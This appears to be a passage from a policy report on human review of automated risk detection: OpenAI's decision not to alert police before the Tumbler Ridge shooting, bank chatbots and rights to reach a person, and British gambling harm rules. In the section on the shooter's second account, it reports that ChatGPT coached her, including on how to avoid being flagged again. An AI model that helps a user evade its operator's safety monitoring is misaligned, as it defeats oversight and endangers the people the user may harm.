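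In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. By then a court had combined several of the mental health cases into a single proceeding in California.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a reference to OpenAI's page on parental controls. It accuses the company, among other things, of collecting children's data without meaningful parental oversight.

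On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to protect children and other vulnerable users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. They object mainly to the chatbot's design and marketing, but Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, also complained that AI companies are "asked to police themselves" and that OpenAI had done so very poorly, according to McLaughlin's *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (2026).

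OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. A court could test that reply, as it applies to the alerts, by asking how many teenagers have a linked parent, how many alerts OpenAI has sent and how many emergencies its software missed.

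## Tumbler Ridge: reviewers saw the account and police were not told

OpenAI can alert a parent or a chosen contact when its reviewers think a ChatGPT user may be suicidal, and it can tell the police when a user seems likely to attack someone else. In June 2025 the company decided not to tell the police about a user who had been describing gun violence, although its software had flagged her account and its staff had reviewed it. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school.

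### The decision in June 2025

The user described violent scenarios over several days, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it then required for a referral.

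About a dozen employees had discussed the messages. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided not to. In April 2026 Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives the user's age as 18 at the time of the attack, so she was 17 or 18 when staff reviewed her account. O'Leary's letter mentions neither her age nor her health, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers knew she might be a minor or ill. Even if they had known, OpenAI had no system for alerting parents until that September.

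### Where the oversight failed

Oversight like this can fail at four points. The software may miss the danger, the reviewers may misjudge it, a danger they recognise may not meet the threshold for action, or the people who recognise it may lack the authority to act.

OpenAI detected the account, and at least some of its employees judged the danger correctly. By OpenAI's explanation, the failure was in its threshold for telling the police. The Wall Street Journal's report suggests that authority was also a problem, because the employees who wanted to call the police could not persuade the managers who made the decision.

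The remedy depends on which of these was to blame. If the managers correctly applied a bad rule, a better rule may be enough. But "credible and imminent" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and managers who read the old rule narrowly could do the same with a new one. Internal records could show whether the employees thought the case met the threshold or wanted to act even though it didn't. Those records may become public in court, since the victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI.

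In Allegheny County, hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with the highest scores, whereas at OpenAI, reviewers apparently needed managers' approval to refer a case to the police. The company could instead let experienced reviewers refer a case unless a manager rejects the referral in writing, with reasons that an outside auditor can read.

The managers' decision may look worse in hindsight than it was. Staff might have urged them to report many other users who never hurt anyone, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often that happened. But if such debates were rare, the fact that a dozen employees debated this account was a reason to take it seriously.

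### The second account

After the ban, the user opened another account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had coached her while she was using this account, including on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article.

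The ban may therefore have made her harder to watch, because OpenAI had cut off the account its staff knew about and the police had no reason to look for her. Banning an account stops someone from using that account to plan an attack but doesn't change their intentions.

OpenAI now plans to intervene automatically in more cases. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This could stop ChatGPT from encouraging an attack. But the user could switch to another account or another company's chatbot, and unless a person also reads the ended chat, nobody will have considered whether someone is in danger.

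### A more flexible threshold

Under the revised criteria, OpenAI can refer users to the police even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. For example, reviewers could report someone who writes for days about revenge on his classmates but never mentions a weapon or a date. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. That investigation uses structured criteria and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

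So the threshold still contains the words "imminent" and "credible", but the evidence that can satisfy them has changed. That may not be enough for a case like this one. According to Narcity, Mother Jones reported that the user, on her first account, had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall. If so, she had already named a target, and OpenAI probably judged the threshold unmet because it saw no sign that she was about to act. She attacked eight months later, in a different place. The managers may have been right that the danger wasn't imminent but wrong to think it was therefore safe not to tell the police.

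O'Leary claims that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had a strong interest in saying so, and whoever reassessed the account knew what had happened since. A better test would be to give reviewers a large batch of old cases, including this one, without telling them the outcomes. That would show whether they would refer this account and how many harmless people they would also report.

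According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, so some of the changes may have been in place before the attack. If they were, applying them to accounts it had already banned might have alerted police to this one in time. The office of Canada's AI minister says that OpenAI has since reviewed past cases. The number it then referred to police would be a good measure of how much the criteria had changed in practice.

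### What 200 referrals can show

On 30 October 2026, in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI claimed it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post gives no figure for any earlier quarter and doesn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the post doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI banned.

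That is about one referral for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Possessing such material is itself a crime, but writing about violence usually isn't, so reviewers of violent conversations have to predict what someone will do.

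The number of referrals alone can't show how well reviewers predict violence. Suppose that 20 of the 200 people referred would have attacked someone. OpenAI found 80% of such users if ChatGPT had 25 of them that quarter, but only 5% if it had 400. Either way, it reported 180 people who would have hurt nobody. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many the reviewers dismissed, what the police found when they investigated, and how many users committed violence after reviewers had decided against a referral, as happened at Tumbler Ridge. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because a false alarm and a prevented attack can look the same afterwards.

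OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company promises anonymised examples and "relevant data" but doesn't commit to particular measures. If OpenAI chooses the examples, it will probably choose its successes.

Outsiders can check some of ChatGPT's other safeguards. The non-profit Common Sense Media found that the teen version often alerted parents late or not at all, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Testing police referrals in the same way could send officers to someone's home, so an auditor would need OpenAI's help to stop each test before police are sent.

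### Referrals that may have prevented harm

OpenAI's October post links to news reports on two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One is a Florida cyberstalking case, apparently that of a man who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that police arrested him after a referral from OpenAI. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

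This is the closest thing to a confirmed success. *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, concludes that the intervention "plausibly prevented harm". It would be hard to claim more, because nobody knows whether he would have carried out the threat. But he had named a victim and a deadline, so his messages would probably have met the old threshold too. The case supports having referrals, but it doesn't show that a lower threshold would prevent more violence.

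In the other, less clear case, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Rijo reports that the authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators can't tell whether the chatbot encouraged him or he was answering its questions. The OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) adds that he talked about harming himself, so he may have needed help as well as supervision.

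### The cost of a lower threshold

The more readily OpenAI contacts the police, the more often officers will visit people who are ill, angry or writing fiction. The bereaved woman from the opening section might type, in a bad moment, that she wants to kill the doctor who treated her husband. A friend would probably recognise this as grief, but a reviewer who has never met her has to decide from the text whether to contact the police.

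A tactical police unit in Strasbourg arrested a 37-year-old man in April 2026 after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted the French authorities, according to Particle News, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI. Officers searched his home and found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked a chatbot questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors hospitalised him against his will. He may have needed treatment, but an armed arrest is a dangerous and frightening way for a sick person to get it.

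Current technology cannot distinguish a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one, according to Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. He thinks a credible threat shows up only in patterns across several sessions. Looking for those patterns means keeping and reading more of what people write, which further reduces their privacy. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, warns that monitoring software may flag minority groups more often because of biased training data. Fear of the police could also discourage people from talking to chatbots about their mental health.

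A lower threshold for referral would do less harm if borderline cases went first to threat assessment specialists or a mental health crisis team, who could speak to the person or their family, rather than to armed officers. TechCentral.ie describes a proposal for independent bodies that would set reporting rules and assess threats while protecting users' anonymity. Such a body would also take the final decision away from a company's managers, who may have their own reasons to avoid or encourage referrals.

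### Whether companies have a duty to warn

In many places therapists must act if a patient seriously threatens someone. This duty comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The case also shows that telling the police may not be enough.

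Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder told TechCentral.ie that the duty doesn't clearly extend to chatbots. It depends on a "special relationship" between therapist and patient, which the law doesn't recognise between a chatbot and its user. Chinmayi Sharma adds that therapists have a licence and training in assessing threats, while AI companies have neither the expertise nor the professional accountability. Her point counts against copying the therapist's duty exactly, but it also supports requiring companies to employ people with that expertise.

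The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) explains that privacy law generally bars American technology companies from revealing users' private conversations. Federal law permits disclosure in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but doesn't require it. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. A narrower duty to report only dangers that a company's own reviewers have already recognised would avoid some of that problem and still apply to Tumbler Ridge. However, it might tempt companies to review less so that they had fewer dangers to report.

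In its lawsuit, filed in California on 21 September 2026, British Columbia argues that OpenAI should have alerted the police. The court has not yet ruled on the claim.

### Canada's response

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) explains that chatbots would have to interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct users to human help. Companies would also have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, under the supervision of a new Digital Safety Commission.

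The bill was still before Parliament when CityNews published *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* in late September 2026. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, expected it to pass and thought that it and existing offences would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, wants the Criminal Code changed as well, so that companies and the people who run them can be prosecuted.

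Directing the user to a helpline would have done little for the people of Tumbler Ridge if she had ignored it. OpenAI's managers faced a harder question in June 2025, when they had to decide whether to tell the police about someone who might be dangerous but didn't seem about to act. Bruno asks who should set the threshold for reporting and who should check it, and warns that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. The Digital Safety Commission could start by asking OpenAI for the cases in which reviewers recommended telling the police and managers refused.

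## Bank and customer-service chatbots: reaching a person

Customers of banks and other large companies often ask for a person and can't reach one. The delay can be expensive for someone who has just lost an income or found a payment they don't recognize on a statement. Several European laws now give customers a right to reach a person, but in most cases only if they ask.

### Customers caught in loops

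In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots and that about 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. The agency quoted complaints from people stuck in what it called "doom loops". One had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. Another was trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles.

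Some chatbots also failed to recognise disputes. A bank can't investigate a wrong payment until it notices that the customer is disputing it, but the CFPB warned that software might respond only to particular words. Even if it did respond, a chatbot might just repeat the account information that the customer had said was wrong. People with limited English were at a particular disadvantage.

Complaints can't show how often this happened, because people who get a quick answer have no reason to complain. The CFPB also cited a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot felt more frustrated afterwards and 78% still needed a person, but it gave no separate figure for banks. Many chatbots in 2023 relied on menus and keywords. Newer language models recognize far more ways of phrasing a problem, so they probably miss fewer disputes. However, a chatbot that correctly identifies a complaint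 may still be unable to refund a fee.

The CFPB doubted that competition would solve the problem. Chatbots are cheaper than staff, customers discover bad service only after signing up, and borrowers usually can't choose the company that collects their mortgage payments.

The 2023 report created no legal duties. In August 2024 the agency announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not issued the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. The next month the agency's new acting head told staff to stop most of their work, and the administration then tried to dismiss most of them. Older US laws still require banks to investigate certain errors, but they don't give customers a right to speak to a person.

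### Rights to a person in the EU

EU law gives consumers no general right to reach a person that applies across all industries. Inside Privacy explains that companies must give consumers a postal address, a telephone number and an email address, and that the CJEU requires contact to be direct, quick and effective. A chatbot therefore can't be the only way to contact a company. But a telephone number doesn't help consumers reach a person if software answers the call and won't transfer it.

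Financial customers have further rights under two directives that began to apply in 2026. The first, Directive 2023/2673, covers financial contracts made online or by telephone and took effect on 19 June, according to Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* (2026). If a firm uses a chatbot or an automated adviser, the customer can insist on dealing with a person. Hogan Lovells' *Current status and recap on background to the new Directive* explains that this is meant to help customers understand how the contract would affect their finances.

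Lawyers disagree about how long this right lasts. CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023) states that it applies before the contract is signed, during its term and at renewal. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* limits it to justifiable cases once the customer has signed. Under the narrower reading, a bank could refuse to let a customer speak to a person if the customer understands the loan but can't pay it.

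The second, the Consumer Credit Directive, has applied since 20 November. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), it covers loans of up to €100,000 and some "buy now, pay later" credit. If a lender uses automated processing to check whether an applicant can repay, the applicant can ask for a person to review the check, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if the decision isn't "solely" automated.

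That right helps people applying for credit. For borrowers who have fallen behind on payments, Article 35 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to show "reasonable forbearance", where appropriate, before they begin enforcement. Lenders must consider the borrower's circumstances and direct people in difficulty to independent debt advice. These duties apply even if the borrower doesn't ask for a person, but they don't require the lender to provide one, so software could choose what to offer.

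Many borrowers will not benefit for some time because most existing loans stay under the old rules until they end, Calea Europeană notes. Origo's *Kész csoda* (2026) reports that in January the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to confirm that they had fully written the directive into national law. Portugal had not published a draft law a few months before the November date, according to ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* (2026). Without a national law, a customer can't rely on the directive directly against a private lender.

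The Commission now wants to extend the right to reach a person to other industries. Its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let customers who have signed a contract reach someone free of charge if other channels are not effective, but would exempt investment services, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). Companies could keep their chatbots, but existing customers left without a solution would need another option, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

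Under the condition about effectiveness, a company might claim that its chatbot works because most conversations end without a complaint, even though some of those customers gave up. Another article would let courts and regulators demand evidence of how an interface works and affects consumers, which would make that claim easier to test. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the proposal appeared, gave the end of 2028 as the earliest likely date for the Act to be in force.

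### Three minutes in Spain

Spain already has a broader law, Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), which covers basic services, such as energy, water and transport, and large companies in other sectors. Customers can ask a chatbot for a person at any point. Companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes, on average, and may not cut customers off because the wait is too long.

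The law also gives priority to telephone callers who are disabled or at least 65. The staff who answer and the people who design the chatbots must be trained on vulnerable customers. If a company's compliance is in doubt, the company must prove that it complied. The law firm Monlex (2026) says companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, although the law's preamble mentions only six months from the law's entry into force a year earlier.

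A company that receives 10,000 requests a month could still meet the target if 500 people waited an hour, and because the target is an average, all 500 might have called on the same busy morning.

The same law reformed the separate rules for banks, which are less strict about how quickly calls must be answered. A bank that offers telephone or electronic support must provide human agents, including staff who can help vulnerable callers reach its complaints service. But it has to answer calls only as quickly as its resources allow, and usually only during business hours. Customers must make formal complaints in writing, which may be difficult for some of the people the telephone support is meant to help.

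### Good outcomes in Britain

Britain's FCA regulates outcomes and largely leaves firms to decide how to achieve them. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to support them without unreasonable barriers. Neither the Duty nor the FCA's guidance on vulnerable customers gives everyone a right to reach a person, so in principle a bank could rely heavily on a chatbot if it could show that customers in difficulty had good outcomes. The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Duty. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach and asked for guidance by the end of the year.

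The British approach has advantages. A company can meet Spain's target with staff who answer quickly and solve nothing, but under the Duty it would still have to explain the poor results. Some people also find it easier to discuss debt with software than with a stranger. However, it is harder for a customer to check compliance with the Duty than with a three-minute limit, because one bad conversation doesn't show whether a bank is failing vulnerable people in general.

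The bank may also not know how vulnerable customers' results compare with everyone else's, because most vulnerable customers don't tell their bank that they are vulnerable. Suppose that half of a bank's customers are vulnerable, and that 30% of them get a bad result compared with 10% of the others. If the bank knows about only 42% of the vulnerable customers, it will count the rest in its comparison group, which raises that group's rate of bad results to about 17%. The bank will then see a gap of about 13 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

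### One customer and three triggers

Suppose the bereaved woman from the opening section has a car loan that her husband's wages used to cover, and has missed two payments. At eleven at night she asks her bank's chatbot whether she can pay on the 28th instead of the 1st. She doesn't mention his death or say that she needs help.

A customer in debt might ask a chatbot how to change a payment date but never ask for a person, perhaps because she is ashamed of the debt or doesn't know that a bank can pause payments. If the bank waits for her to ask, she won't reach anyone. The chatbot answers her question, she closes the app, and the bank may record the conversation as a success. Customers should still always be able to ask for a person. A button lets them do this without the bank monitoring anyone, and it works even if the chatbot misunderstands everything they type.

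The bank could instead use software to infer vulnerability from signs such as mentions of illness or debt in a chat, or long pauses or a shaking voice on the telephone. Her question about a date contains no such signs. Her voice might reveal more, but it could also mislead the software, since people also pause because they are tired, have a speech impairment or are speaking a second language. In the EU, software that infers emotions from a voice would also be subject to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

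The bank would also have to decide what the software should look for. The table applies a hypothetical detector to 100,000 conversations. The detector finds 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In the first row, 49% of customers are assumed to be vulnerable, as in the FCA's survey of British adults. In the second, 2% are assumed to need to speak to a person that day.

| What the software looks for | True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Conversations sent to a person |
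| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any vulnerability | 49,000 | 34,300 | 5,100 | 39,400 |
| An immediate need for a person | 2,000 | 1,400 | 9,800 | 11,200 |

In the first row, 87% of the flags are correct, but the bank sends two in five conversations to its staff, including many from people who only want to know their balance. The second row is closer to what the bank needs, but only one flag in eight is correct and 600 people who need help don't get it. A flag can also reveal something about a customer's health that she chose not to disclose. Many people tell their bank nothing because they fear getting a worse deal, and the bank could confirm that fear if it stores the flag and uses it in later lending decisions.

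The third option is to send certain subjects, such as arrears, bereavement and suspected fraud, to a person every time. The bank doesn't need to interpret the woman's question, because its records show two missed payments. There may be nobody on duty at eleven at night, but the chatbot can arrange a call for the morning and stop any late fees until then. The caller can ask what has changed, and the woman may then mention her husband.

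Of the three triggers, only the subject of the chat connects her to a person. Using that trigger also costs money and refers people who don't need help, such as someone whose payment failed because their bank card expired. If 3% of 100,000 borrowers were two payments behind, calling each of them for 20 minutes would take 1,000 hours. The bank could reduce the time spent on calls by sending a reminder after the first missed payment and calling only after the second. Some people would still not answer, because they avoid calls from anyone they owe money.

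A rule about arrears also misses people who keep up their payments by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere. Bereavement and fraud are harder to cover than arrears, because the bank often learns about them only from the customer. If a customer types "I didn't buy this", the software has to recognise a dispute, and the CFPB reported in 2023 that chatbots can fail to do so. Fraud is also urgent, because the money may be gone within minutes.

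A bank could sensibly combine the three by sending those subjects to a person automatically and giving everyone else a button. It could then use inference only to decide whom staff should speak to first. A false alarm would make another customer wait a few minutes longer, and a vulnerable customer who was missed would still keep her place in the queue.

### A person who can change the outcome

The woman also needs someone who can do something about her loan. The CFPB quotes a complaint from a customer who tried to dispute a charge through a bank's chat. An agent promised to open a dispute and didn't. A second promised the same but couldn't provide a case number, and after another 48 hours the customer was talking to a third. The customer complained that there was no way to reach a person "who can actually resolve the situation." It isn't clear whether the agents were people or software, and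 it would have made little difference to the customer.

The European rules differ in the powers they give the person a customer reaches. The directive on distance contracts mainly entitles customers to an explanation. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a reviewer has to reconsider the lender's assessment, which is more useful to someone who has been refused credit. Spain's general law lets a dissatisfied customer ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same conversation or call back that working day, but it doesn't specify what the supervisor can grant.

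Spanish law requires banks to have a complaints department that decides independently of the commercial staff. A bank may also appoint an independent customer ombudsman, whose decisions in a customer's favour bind the bank. In Britain, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, but the firm usually has up to eight weeks to answer the complaint first. By then, the woman, who hasn't even asked for help, could have missed two more payments. She would also have to complain to start the process.

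The first person she speaks to therefore needs the authority to waive a late fee, pause collection and agree a lower payment. Some limits are justified, because a criminal impersonating a customer could exploit staff who have unlimited authority. The bank could let staff pause fees and collection immediately but require a supervisor's approval for large refunds. Companies might also limit staff's authority simply to save money. The CFPB suggested that some companies might choose automated systems because these systems are less likely to waive fees or negotiate. A company with that motive could just as easily hire people and forbid them to make concessions.

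Waiting times alone won't show this, so a bank should also record how many customers in arrears leave a conversation with a new arrangement, how many have to contact it again about the same problem, and how many are still keeping up their payments three months later. It should read a random sample of the chats in which customers in arrears never reached a person. A regulator could also arrange a test account that is two payments behind, have someone ask the chatbot about changing the payment date, and check whether anyone from the bank calls.

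## Online gambling: manual review of automated harm detection

Online gambling companies record the time and size of every deposit and bet, so they have much more evidence of whether a customer is in trouble than a bank's chatbot, which may have only a few typed lines. British rules require the companies to search these records for signs of harm. If the signs are strong, software must act before any member of staff has looked at the account. At OpenAI, by contrast, a reviewer approves each self-harm alert before it goes out.

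There is a good reason to let the software block a customer before a person reviews the case. Someone can lose thousands of pounds if the decision waits until morning, while a mistaken block only stops them gambling for an evening.

### What the code requires

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* is the current text of Social Responsibility Code 3.4.3, which applies to most companies licensed to offer gambling online or by telephone in Great Britain. These companies must monitor customers from when they open an account and respond more strongly as signs of harm increase. A company that breaches the code risks a financial penalty, the loss of its licence or prosecution.

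Under paragraph 11, companies must use automated processes to act on strong indicators of harm. They must also "manually review their operation in each individual customer's case" and let customers contest automated decisions that affect them. Read literally, the review requirement means a person must check every automated block.

The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022, revised August 2023) requires less. If software alone makes a decision that significantly affects a customer, the company must tell the customer about the decision and the right to contest it. A substantive manual review is necessary only if the customer contests the decision. The law firm Harris Hagan reads the rule the same way. The guidance also allows a block to stay in place until a member of staff has considered what to do next, so the regulator seems to expect that someone will eventually look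 at the case. But it sets no deadline in minutes or hours, unlike Spain, which sets one for customers who ask for a person.

If blocks are reviewed only when customers object, the reviews also cover an unrepresentative group. Those who object probably include many who badly want to keep gambling, while someone who is relieved by the block may say nothing and never hear from anyone.

### From a late deposit to a block

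The code lists seven kinds of indicator: the amount spent, patterns of spending, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, what customers tell the company, their use of tools such as deposit limits, and account activity. The Gambling Commission gives examples of each, such as chasing losses for gambling behaviour and a failed deposit for account activity. A failed deposit may mean the customer is gambling with money they don't have. None of these proves harm by itself, so companies also need combinations of indicators that trigger automatic action.

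Suppose the bereaved woman from the opening section usually bets £20 at weekends. The table shows what happens to her one Tuesday night, using an invented score that triggers a message at 40 points and a block at 70.

| Time | What she does | Score | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:30 pm | Deposits £50 | 15 | The software keeps monitoring |
| 12:40 am | Makes her third deposit in an hour and raises her stakes after losing | 45 | A pop-up shows what she has spent and suggests a limit |
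| 1:50 am | Has a deposit declined and tries another card | 75 | The software blocks deposits, stops marketing and bonus offers, and tells her she can contest the block |
| 9:15 am | Nothing | 75 | A member of staff reads the record and telephones her |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the member of staff is a switch, because the block takes effect and stays in place unless she changes it. On the phone, she might learn that the customer's husband has died, which no betting record contains. Under the guidance, a bereavement is a reason to look for other signs of harm and monitor the account closely. The company can also set a limit for the customer, or close the account if the concern is serious. If the customer doesn't answer, it may be appropriate to keep the account restricted until someone reaches her.

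### Where the protection failed

Several companies have paid large settlements because a step in this sequence failed. The regulator's statements show which steps failed, but not how often, because they describe only selected customers.

At Paddy Power and Betfair, the main fault was detection. The Gambling Commission's *Paddy Power Betfair Public Statement* (2025) describes a Betfair customer who staked £86,000 over 16 days in late 2023 and lost £6,000. The customer received four automated contacts, but nobody reviewed the account. Another customer lost £12,300 in five weeks before the company tried to make contact. When the attempt failed, the company set a £500 monthly deposit limit and let the customer keep gambling. Alerts nearly always came the day after a gambling session. The companies paid £2 million in December 2025.

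Their owner, Flutter, told SBC News (2025) that there was "no suggestion" that any of the customers reviewed had experienced harm, and that the vast majority of its checks now happen in real time. The regulator's statement covers what these customers staked and lost but not what happened to them afterwards, so it doesn't establish whether they were harmed. However, a company can breach the code without proof of harm, because the code is about reducing risk.

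Football Pools' rules required a risk profile as soon as a customer reached a spending trigger. According to the Gambling Commission's *Football Pools Limited Public Statement* (2025), staff created some profiles two months late, and low staffing had left a large backlog. One new customer deposited about £4,100 in two weeks and set off a financial alert, but the company didn't select the customer for a conversation about safer gambling. Football Pools paid £375,000 in March 2025, partly for failings in its anti-money-laundering controls.

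The Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) reports that Petfre, which runs Betfred's online business, contacted a customer who had passed a deposit trigger, then decided to take no further action. Within 24 hours the customer had deposited and lost another £17,900. After flagging an account for review, Petfre's system would not flag it for another review for seven days. The company paid £900,000 in June 2026.

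Petfre's seven-day gap is a serious design mistake because one judgement about a customer reduced that customer's protection for a week. Even if a reviewer reasonably decides that a customer is fine one day, the software should still be able to stop that customer the next.

Human reviews can also be too shallow to help. At QuinnBet, which paid £609,104 in August 2026, the system flagged an account for time spent gambling, but reviewers looked at the customer's finances instead and chose to "continue to monitor", according to the Gambling Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026). Reviewers also didn't routinely read earlier reviews. The software failed to flag another customer who placed about 4,800 bets one day and 7,000 the next, an average of almost five a minute over the second day.

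A system error at AG Communications disabled the daily loss limit on some accounts, and one customer lost about £7,000 in just over four hours in the early morning. The Gambling Commission found that the person who manually reviewed the account did not notice that the customer had exceeded the limit. The error affected 176 customers, who deposited £220,334 more than they should have been able to. The reviewer had the betting history, just as Allegheny's hotline workers had family records to compare with a faulty score, but access to such evidence doesn't ensure that reviewers use it.

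QuinnBet was also in breach because it relied on staff to suspend accounts that showed strong indicators of harm. Yet in *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m for regulatory failures* (2025), the Gambling Commission's director of enforcement, John Pierce, warned against "over-reliance on automation". The two positions are compatible because software has to stop the gambling at two in the morning, when few staff are working, and a person has to decide what should happen next. The four automated messages sent to the Betfair customer were no substitute for that decision.

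### Letters, calls and automated messages

The best evidence that human contact changes how people gamble comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. Jonsson and colleagues selected customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending and matched them in 1,003 groups of three. In each group, they randomly assigned one customer to receive a telephone call, one to receive a letter and one to receive neither. The calls encouraged customers to reflect on their gambling and helped them to change it if they wished.

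The researchers measured theoretical loss, which is the amount someone bets multiplied by the share the company keeps on average. A customer who bets £1,000 on a game with a 5% house advantage has a theoretical loss of £50, whatever the actual result. Using this measure removes most of the effect of luck. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* gives the results after 12 weeks, and *Reaching Out to Big Losers* gives those for the full year.

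| Type of contact | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

Telephoning customers initially reduced their theoretical loss by 26 percentage points more than no contact did, and by 23 points more over the year. Writing to them reduced it by 12 points more than no contact at first, but by 6 points more over the year.

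The trial included a follow-up contact, so these effects can't be credited to a single call. They are large but may be somewhat overestimated. A chart of the year's results covers only the 596 people in each group for whom the trial went to plan. If the percentages come from the same people, they leave out customers who never answered the telephone, who may also have been less willing to change. The trial also can't show whether some customers moved their gambling to another company. It compared calls with letters, so it doesn't directly show how a call compares with a pop-up that appears during play.

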